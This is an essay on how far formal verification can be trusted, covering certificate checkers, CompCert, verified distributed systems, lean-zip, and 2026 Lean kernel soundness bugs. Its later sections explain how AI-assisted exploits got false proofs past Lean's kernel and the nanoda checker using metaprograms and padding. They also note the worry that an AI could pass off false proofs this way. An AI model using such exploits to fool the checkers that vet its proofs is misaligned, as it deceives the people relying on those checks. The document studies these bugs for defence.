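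Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge programs, uses the same component, at least in its open-source version. One equation of the wrong form could make an entire formula come out unsatisfiable, so either tool could have passed a program with a serious flaw, though TBTL doesn't report any case where this happened. Several blockchain systems that use zero-knowledge proofs hold hundreds of millions of dollars each. NAVe can also translate programs into ordinary integer arithmetic, which avoids the faulty component. Antonino and Jain suggest using both translations at once to save time. Comparing the two answers would also give some protection against bugs like this one.

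### How a certificate works

For SAT solvers, certificates of unsatisfiability are now routine. Take the four clauses from the beginning of this section:

1. (a ∨ b)
2. (a ∨ ¬b)
3. (¬a ∨ b)
4. (¬a ∨ ¬b)

The checker uses unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. The rule cannot be applied yet, because every clause still has two open alternatives. The first line of the certificate supplies a clause with only one, (a), which would mean that a must be true. To test this, the checker supposes that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true and clause 2 requires b to be false, which is impossible, so the checker adds (a) to the list.

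The second and last line of the certificate is the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true. Since a must be true, clause 3 requires b to be true and clause 4 requires b to be false. This contradiction does not depend on any assumption, so no assignment satisfies the four clauses.

On a hard formula, the solver may spend hours finding clauses worth deriving. The checker only has to test the ones in the certificate, so, as with the sorting program, nobody has to trust the solver. Checking is even simpler if each line also lists, in order, the clauses needed to check it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) gives a complete checker in 25 lines of Python.

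Long certificates also include instructions to delete clauses, which saves memory and time. Deletion is safe because removing a requirement cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. DRAT, a widely used certificate format, also allows new clauses that do not follow from the old ones, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For instance, if a problem asks for a colouring of numbers in red and blue, and the two colours are interchangeable, the solver may add a clause making one number red.

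### The Pythagorean triples proof

Certificates can be enormous. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7824 but not for the numbers up to 7825.

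In their formula, each number i has a variable xᵢ, which is true if i is red. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, these are (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅), which means the three are not all blue, and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅), which means they are not all red. A computer can check the colouring for 7824 in a second. For 7825, Heule and colleagues thought a mathematical theorem needed more support than a solver's report of "unsatisfiable".

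They split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes and was too large to share even after compression, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor hours. Checking the proof took about 16,000 more. They had to check that every case was impossible, that the cases together covered all colourings, and that the simplifications made at the start were legitimate.

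Their checker, drat-trim, had not been proven sound. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues therefore wrote a checker in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and proved that whenever it accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever the certificate contains. Coq then translated the checker into OCaml. The team regenerated the triples proof and added the details their checker needed, which brought it to 389 terabytes. The verified checker took 2,608 processor days to accept all million cases. It still relied on Coq's translation, the OCaml compiler and a few substitutions made for speed, such as using OCaml's built-in integers in place of Coq's.

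### From the formula back to the problem

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues say that their result establishes the theorem provided that the formula encodes the problem correctly. No certificate can prove that the encoding is correct, because a certificate concerns only the formula. The program that Heule and colleagues used to write the formula is 19 lines long, so a person can check it by reading it.

A smaller colouring problem shows what could go wrong. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 4 red or blue so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour (a and b may be equal). Making 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue works. If 5 is included, the task is impossible, because 5 is both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If someone asks about the numbers up to 4 but an off-by-one error in the encoding program adds 5, the solver will correctly answer "unsatisfiable", the certificate will pass any sound checker,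 and the user will wrongly conclude that no such colouring of 1 to 4 exists.

*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) addresses this by including the encoding in the proof. It works inside the proof assistant Lean, with constraints such as 3x₁ + 5x₂ ≥ 4, where each x is 0 or 1. The user defines the problem in Lean, writes a function that translates it into constraints, and proves that if the constraints are unsatisfiable, the problem has no solution. An outside solver produces the certificate, and PBLean runs a checker on it that Szeider has proved sound in Lean. PBLean then combines the result with the user's proof to give a theorem about the original problem. An off-by-one error like the one above would make the user's proof fail.

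Szeider's main example concerns Paley graphs. For a prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, take the points 0 to p − 1 and join two of them if their difference is a nonzero square modulo p. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose with no two joined. The encoding requires at least k chosen points and at most one from each joined pair, and if the solver shows that these constraints conflict, k is too many. For p = 101, the solver took about 29 seconds, and PBLean took about three and a half minutes to check a certificate of about 63,000 lines. The maximum is 6 for p = 97 but 5 for p = 101, so it does not always grow with p.

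To reach this size, PBLean runs its checker as compiled code, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Szeider also tried building a full proof for Lean's kernel to check step by step, but this exceeded a one-minute limit for every p from 37 up.

The definition of the problem also remains in the trusted base, so Pollack's question "what theorem is it?" still applies. One of Szeider's smaller results concerns the Ramsey number R(3,3), which is the smallest number of points for which every red and blue colouring of the lines between them contains a triangle of a single colour. R(3,3) is 6, but the Lean theorem reads "ramseyNumber 5", apparently because the Lean definition gives the largest number of points for which such a triangle can still be avoided. The mathematics is correct, but someone who read only the theorem's name and number would get the wrong value.

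### Certificates for SMT solvers

The earlier formula about negative x and y shows why SMT certificates are harder to produce and check. Given that x < 0 and y < 0 exclude both x + y > 0 and x·y < 0, the SAT core can complete the proof by unit propagation. But the certificate also has to justify those two exclusions, the first by adding inequalities and the second by a rule about the signs of products. Text, arrays and finite fields need further rules, and the checker has to implement all of them. The solver must also record its steps in enough detail to make checking easy, without slowing down too much.

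In *Challenges in SMT Proof Production and Checking for Arithmetic Reasoning*, Barbosa calls producing and checking proofs the "de facto standard" for ensuring that SMT solvers are correct, since the solvers are often too complex to verify. The solver cvc5 can now produce detailed proofs for most, but not yet all, of its components.

A certificate could have exposed the finite field bug. To derive a contradiction from 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, the certificate would have had to prove that w₀ and w₁ are each 0 or 1, which nothing in the formula implied. But if the checker's own rule for such sums had also omitted this condition, the checker would have accepted the certificate.

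## Verified compilers and systems that still had bugs

Unlike a certificate, which covers a single answer, a correctness proof covers every run of a program, so nobody has to check the outputs one by one. But the proof applies only to the parts of the program and the properties it addresses. Testers have examined several programs with such proofs, and the bugs they found show what the proofs did not cover.

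In the 1970s, many people doubted that any useful program would ever have a proof of correctness. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain the proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. In one example, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then reached the American result with a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

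They thought a formal proof that a program is correct could never go through this process, because nobody would read its thousands of lines of dull detail. They also thought such proofs were impossible for real software, with its patches, special cases and changing requirements. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They predicted that an automatic verifier would always return "NOT VERIFIED" for a real program.

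Most of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979) agreed with De Millo and his co-authors, but W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification, did not. Maurer answered that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and he hoped people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. De Millo and his co-authors replied that there was no objective evidence that proofs were as effective as even ad hoc testing, only the testimony of people who worked on verification.

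### Random programs for compilers

Better evidence came three decades later, from compilers. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake without warning, a program with faultless source code will still give wrong results. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program does a long series of calculations and prints a number that summarises the final values of its variables. They compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the others, that compiler was probably at fault.

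This method doesn't require knowing the right number in advance. It would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They think this is because most of the bugs are in stages that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs a lot between compilers.

The hard part was generating programs with only one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, after which a compiler may do anything. In another 52 cases, it lets the compiler choose among several options. If a test program involved any of these, two correct compilers could print different numbers. Csmith therefore analyses each program as it generates it, discards unsafe fragments, and adds run-time checks around risky arithmetic.

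Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The most common cause was a faulty test of whether an optimisation was safe. For example, LLVM could shorten the condition "x = c₁ or x < c₂" to "x < c₂", which is safe if c₁ is less than c₂. With c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −3, the change is unsafe because when x is 0, the longer condition is true and the shorter one is false. But LLVM compared the constants as unsigned numbers, so it treated −3 as a huge positive number and made the change.

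CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its optimisations preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith's programs are aimed mainly at a compiler's optimising stages, where Yang and colleagues found 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs. They found none in CompCert's optimising stages, despite testing it for about six years of processor time.

Yang and colleagues found six similar bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover. This stage reads the source code and fills in conversions that the programmer left implicit. Because of one of these bugs, a version of CompCert compiled the line `return -1 <= (1 && x);` so that it returned 0. The right answer is 1, because (1 && x) is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both. CompCert had evidently treated the comparison as unsigned, which was much the same mistake as LLVM's. Partly in response to these bugs, CompCert's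 main developer extended the proof to the conversions.

Two more bugs came from a gap in the specification. CompCert sometimes reserved memory with an instruction that stored the size in a signed 16-bit field, which is too small for a size such as 44,432 bytes. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out this limit, so the proof applied to a slightly different processor from the real one. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

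By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. People who had not built the compiler produced this evidence, which is the kind De Millo and colleagues had said was missing. The evidence is limited because Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory. A clean record also means little unless it covers many programs, since even LLVM 2.8, which had no proof, produced wrong code for only about 0.0002% of a million random programs.

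CompCert refutes the prediction that nobody would ever verify a program large enough for real work. The argument about social processes has held up better. Few people will have read all of CompCert's proof, and confidence in the compiler also comes from outsiders who tried to break it and from a developer who responded to what they found. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's blog, quotes the CompCert result under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen". The 1979 paper still divides opinion. *A polemical overreach* (Lipton, 2019) describes how Harry Lewis planned to include it in a collection of classic papers, but a colleague of his wanted it left out because of its polemical overreach.

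### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service survives if one fails. The servers have to agree on the order of changes even when messages are lost, delayed or duplicated, and the protocols for this are hard to implement correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, ran the servers with duplicated messages and failing disks, and looked for mistakes already found in other systems.

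"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking for them. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

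In most of the shim bugs, the surrounding code did not behave as the proof assumed. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. It also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not mark the ones inside a client's text, so a client could insert a second command. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. An old update that arrived a second time could overwrite a newer one.

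One of the eleven bugs was in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. When a Verdi server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server could run out of stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls, and crash. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it used.

Two of the bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The servers did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a service that counts things, one request could then add more than 1 to the total. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had promised linearizability, a property they did not take to require exactly-once execution. They added a comment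 to the code to clarify this. The other bug was in a sample client program for Chapar, where a check meant to catch inconsistent data tested the wrong variable and could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues also turned the seven-line experiment into a general test. Their tool disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. When they ran the tool on three relevant functions in IronFleet, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that disabled the feature and still passed.

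### A build tool that approved everything

The most serious of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, accept any program, even one that asserted something false. NuBuild ran the Dafny verifier on each file and searched its printed report for errors. If Dafny's solver, Z3, crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary, with a count of the errors Z3 had found, and a separate message about the crash. A crashed solver finds no errors, so the count was zero. NuBuild stopped reading there, recorded the file as verified, and built the program.

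This could easily happen in practice. The IronFleet package combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. Running out of memory could occasionally have had the same effect, which would have been harder to notice, especially since NuBuild could spread the work over many machines. A separate bug made Dafny report that files were verified when it was interrupted on Linux or macOS.

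Fonseca and colleagues found no case in which either fault had let a bad server through. Both faults were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Harvey Abramson had asked in his 1979 letter whether anyone would believe a verifier that had approved itself. A perfect solver would not have helped, because the mistake was in a few lines that read its output. Submitting a false program to see whether the tool rejects it is a simple test that would have exposed the mistake. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running such tests in the environment that produces the final program.

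Maurer had expected that any bugs left in a verified program would be errors in its specification. He gave the example of a program that sends a cheque for $0.00 because its specification doesn't forbid it. Joshua Turner, another letter writer, thought a specification would be as long as the program and just as prone to mistakes. Only two of the 16 bugs were specification errors in this sense. Most came from the code around the proof, a possibility neither writer discusses at length.

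To judge what the proofs had achieved, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. They found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They explain the difference from the verified systems by noting that a verified component can violate its specification only if the code has an error and the specification or verifier has a matching error that hides it.

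That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the unverified systems are mostly much larger and have many more users. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total counts. The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 in the sample. Storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160, so a proof of the protocol alone would have left most of the reported bugs in place. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing list post, objects that the comparison should be with systems whose builders used other methods of checking. He argues that the important question is which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, which the study does not answer.

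### The bugs in lean-zip

People wrote the proofs in the two earlier cases, but ten AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs for lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. They worked in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data.

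Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip also needs its other proofs, which cover the details of the compression format. The theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker would send data that it hasn't compressed.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a Lean-verified library by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. The author gave the code to the AI model Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code nearly 106 million times.

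They exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, to leave room for a header. Addition on a 64-bit processor wraps round at 2⁶⁴, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but let a program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by giving a false size for its contents. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to a test build of 11 April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

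The fuzzers also found a crash in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. The code took the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first. The post at first describes all the code under test, including the archive handling, as verified, and only later explains that nobody had proved any theorems about the archive reader.

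None of the fuzzers found a memory error in the code compiled from Lean. The proofs explain only part of this result, since Lean's design rules out many such errors in any program. Claude itself attributed the result to Lean's type system. The tools also mainly detect crashes and misuse of memory, and were not well suited to finding wrong output, which the main theorem rules out.

Programmers argued online about the post's title. Some thought it misleading because it suggests a hole in the proof. The bugs were in the runtime and the archive reader, and the theorem is true whether or not they are repaired. They were not in Lean's kernel, where a bug could let a false theorem through. Others replied that users run the whole program. If a memory error lets a thief empty someone's account, the victim won't care that the error was in the runtime, especially if the software was promised to be free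 of bugs.

The objectors are right about the theorem, but the post set out to test a broader claim. It summarises the announcement by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, as a guarantee that lean-zip is entirely free of implementation bugs. That claim was false even if bugs in the runtime don't count, because the crash in the archive reader was an implementation bug in lean-zip itself.

### Proofs and physical machines

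Somebody could extend the proof to the archive reader, then to the runtime, then to the operating system. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that such extensions could never guarantee what a computer will do. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

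In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They wrote that he was attacking a straw man, since the field did not claim to give an absolute guarantee of how a program would run on hardware. Fetzer answered in the same pages that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had claimed just that. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He denied thinking that proofs were useless, and in a later online exchange he wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

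By then the two sides were arguing largely about what verification researchers had promised. Leslie Lamport makes a similar complaint about the 1979 paper in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He writes that the paper contrasted a reasonable engineering approach that used no proofs with an unrealistic view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, though he adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of them.

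Fetzer's distinction is sound, and the proofs of CompCert, Verdi and lean-zip are all relative in his sense. But the bugs in these three tests were all in software and specifications that somebody could have tested or brought into the proof, and none came from a physical fault in a machine. Verdi's stack overflow and the 23-byte buffer in Lean's runtime come closest to Fetzer's concern, since in both cases the machine had a limit that the code did not allow for. People can write such limits into a specification. IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages would always fit into a network packet, whereas Verdi's servers crashed or stopped responding when a message was too large.

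A proof helps testers partly by narrowing where they need to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite that skips the verified code and concentrates on the specification, the tools and the shim layer, which typically come to a few hundred lines. The suite detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so the figure does not show how many new ones it would catch.

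## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

The bugs in lean-zip were all outside Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final decision to accept a proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a proof that exploited a bug in the kernel itself to conclude that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker that people run to guard against bugs in the kernel.

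### Why people trust a kernel

*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Mathematicians rarely write those expressions themselves. They write in a more convenient language, use tactics (programs that search for proof steps), or ask an AI model for the whole proof. Lean translates the result into one long, detailed expression, which the kernel checks. Rocq has the same design. According to Rocq Prover's *Core language*, the kernel processes only a core language, and other software translates notations and similar conveniences into it. However many bugs the translators, tactics and AI models have, the kernel should still reject a bad expression.

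Lean gives every expression a type. For instance, the type of 3 is "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its elements are its proofs, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. As Lean's blog explains, a false statement such as 1 = 0 is an empty type because it has no proofs.

Lean also has a statement called False, which is empty by definition. To define a function on a type, a user says what it returns for each way of building an element of that type. There is no way to build an element of False, so a function from False to any other type needs no cases, and Lean allows it. Such a function is harmless as long as nobody has an input for it, but if the kernel ever accepts an element of False, the function turns it into a proof of the Collatz conjecture, its negation, or anything else.

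So one soundness bug in the kernel can make every statement provable, though existing proofs that don't use the bug are unaffected. Even a kernel without bugs would leave some doubt. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a Lean proof also depends on the consistency of Lean's underlying theory, which the kernel doesn't check.

### Honest users and hostile ones

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can pass expressions directly to the kernel. They can therefore be used to attack the kernel in ways that have little to do with logic. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) used a metaprogram to disguise −4,294,967,296 as a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic then confirmed two contradictory comparisons, which allowed a short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem.

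Henrik Böving, who works on Lean's checking tools, replied in the same discussion that the everyday version of Lean assumes a well-meaning user and takes shortcuts for speed. Another tool, comparator, is for checking proofs from users who may not be well-meaning. It writes the submitted proof out as plain text, without any hostile code or corrupted memory, and then checks the text against a statement that the user trusts. In Hanson's case, the disguised number appeared as 4,294,967,296 and the proof failed.

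Comparator still relies on a kernel to check proofs, so it cannot make up for every bug in the kernel's rules. Users worried about such bugs can add an independent checker. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Rute (2025) warned in December that an AI might make a false proof look believable by exploiting a real soundness bug in Lean, though such tricks had been rare until then.

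### The first bugs of 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. Stérin reported seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in the independent checkers for Lean. Leonardo de Moura answered that each Lean kernel bug so far had been caught by at least one independent kernel.

De Moura's record is better evidence than Roxanne's list of gauge readings. A checker should always reject a proof of False, so anyone can recognize a wrong acceptance without a second checker. But the record covers only bugs that people had already found, and by March few people had used strong AI models to look for bugs.

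On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean lets users define a value and then hide it, so that later proofs can refer to it only by name. The kernel did not check these hidden values for undefined variables. The release notes from Lean (2026) played the bug down, noting that exploiting it required running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where the metaprogram could already cheat more directly, and that the bug did not affect comparator.

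Kumar published the Collatz proof three days later, and that one did get past comparator.

### How one expression passed both checkers

Lean users define a new type by listing the ways to build its elements. A tree, for example, can be a node that carries a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because it uses Tree inside another type, List. To check a nested definition, the kernel makes a specialized copy of the outer type. Here it takes the general definition of a list and replaces the item type with Tree. This gives a new type, "list of trees", which the kernel can check together with Tree.

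List has one parameter, the type of its items. Suppose an outer type called Box has two parameters, the type of its contents and a label, but its definition never uses the label. The kernel's special-purpose copy of Box then has no place for the label, so the copy omits it. The kernel checks the copy, finds no errors, and accepts the original definition, including the label it never checked.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes this as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The label could be an expression that breaks the typing rules, for instance by treating a value of one type as a value of an unrelated type. The kernel then treated the whole definition as sound, and a skilled attacker could use the mismatch to prove False. An ordinary user could not have done this by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks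 the label and reports an error. The attacker needed a metaprogram to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did not have this bug. It checked the label that the official kernel skipped, but the same proof exploited a different flaw in nanoda. The label was a projection, an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection names the kind of structure it applies to, and a checker has to confirm that the value is of that kind. The older version of nanoda left out this comparison, so it wrongly accepted the bad expression, just as it would have accepted a request for the first coordinate of something that wasn't a point.

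Jeremy Chen had reported the flaw in nanoda, and its developers had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. The current version of nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof. Kumar had used AI to produce the proof. He believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the two reports came so close together because models able to find such bugs had only just become available.

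VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the public vulnerability record, attributes a missing projection check to the official kernel as well, whereas de Moura attributes that flaw only to nanoda. It also describes how the published demonstration pads two expressions until the short codes that the kernel uses to compare them match. This padding, which nobody would write by mistake, kept results the kernel had stored earlier from interfering.

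### Repairs and further bugs

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier fuzzed lean-zip, reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The release note recommends that anyone who may face malicious proofs also update nanoda.

The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the two July fixes. They classify three of the other ten as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a fix for a possible one. The rest are precautions or fixes for harmless faults. In the only newly found bug that could get past comparator, the kernel failed to recognise that some expressions might stand for the type of all propositions.

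In September, the security company Trail of Bits announced a "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that fits in a few lines. It relied on a bug in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and takes the answer as true. By using it alongside the logical definition, Trail of Bits could prove that the piece was both empty and not empty.

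This bug was outside the kernel, which had only accepted an axiom produced by `native_decide`. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included that axiom, so a careful reader could see that the proof depended on the compiler. Kumar's exploit leaves no such trace, because the resulting proof of False uses no axioms. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

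OpenAI also used AI to test Lean and reported three more soundness issues, which version 4.34.0 fixed. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two separate proofs of False.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a hostile paper about automated proof, borrows the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and contrasts these bugs with the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". This criticism is fair, because the kernel accepted false proofs. But the paper is wrong to blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", because nanoda and the kernel had different bugs.

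A better example of a shared blind spot is lean4lean, another checker for Lean. Its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel, so it inherited the bug with the label. Someone who had run Kumar's proof through both checkers would have seen both accept it because of the same mistake.

### Do separate programs fail separately?

The case for running several checkers is that they seldom make the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, an article about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, says in passing that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

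Engineers have used the same idea, called N-version programming, since 1978. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the majority result is used. With three versions, any one can fail without doing harm. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the cost of writing a program several times limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems, and that people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

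The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of one program from a common specification, then ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but more than one version failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they had studied, according to Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software.

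Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had misdescribed the experiment. It covered one program, and its exact numbers don't carry over to others, but it does show that having different people write each version is not enough to make failures independent. Further experiments may not settle whether failures are independent in very reliable software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence there, and that the arguments for taking it as an axiom are too weak.

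### Counting shared mistakes

The Lean Kernel Arena is now a test of this kind for Lean's checkers, running them on a common set of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, it covered 36 checkers, written in languages ranging from C++ and Haskell to COBOL and TeX, and included 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject.

Some of the invalid proofs are based on real exploits. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes one that depends on how Lean compares expressions. A checker can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. Some kernels stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that let them confirm that A equals C for certain expressions but not for others. The test uses this inconsistency to prove False. No checker in the November table accepts the proof.

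Fourteen of the 97 invalid proofs still get past at least one checker. Seven get past one checker, two get past two, four get past three, and one gets past six. The official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97. The collection also seems to include the Collatz bug, as a test named "nested-unused-param", which a checker called metalean-fast still accepts.

Nine checkers make these mistakes, 29 in all. If the mistakes were spread at random among the 97 proofs, we would expect about 4 cases of two checkers accepting the same invalid proof. The table contains 29 such pairs, 15 of them from the proof that six checkers accept. Part of the excess arises because some checkers are related. Metalean-slow and metalean-fast use the same version of the same code, and nanoclo-fortran is presumably related to nanoclo. Counting only one checker from each of those families leaves 12 pairs, compared with about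 2 expected.

This calculation is rough because some checkers decline some tests and the tests are not a random sample of bad proofs, but the result fits Knight and Leveson's. Some parts of the logic are harder to get right than others, and people who write checkers separately tend to make mistakes in the same parts. Of the seven proofs that more than one checker accepts, four have "nested" in their names, and the Collatz bug was also in the handling of nested types.

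A perfect score in the Arena is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone can download most of the tests and correct a checker until it passes them, so the scores mostly measure whether a checker avoids known bugs.

N-version systems usually go by majority vote, but someone who runs several proof checkers can insist that every one of them accept the proof. A single sound checker is then enough to stop a false proof. In the table, 28 of the 36 checkers reject even the invalid proof that six accept (the other two decline to judge it). But one bad checker can also block a valid proof. Two of the checkers in the Arena wrongly reject Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

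### Searching for a proof that passes

None of these counts explains what happened in July, because the bugs in the kernel and in nanoda really were unrelated.

Suppose the official kernel and the old nanoda each accept, independently, one in a million of the invalid proofs that people produce by honest mistake. Then only one in a trillion passes both checkers, and a user can ignore the risk. But someone who wants to get past both checkers needs only one invalid proof that both accept. It doesn't matter how rare such proofs are, as long as a search can find one.

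The kernel's bug made that search easier because the kernel did not check the label at all, so the label could be anything, including an expression chosen to exploit another program's bug. Lean's release note acknowledges this. A third checker might also have accepted the false disproof if one expression could exploit both its flaw and nanoda's.

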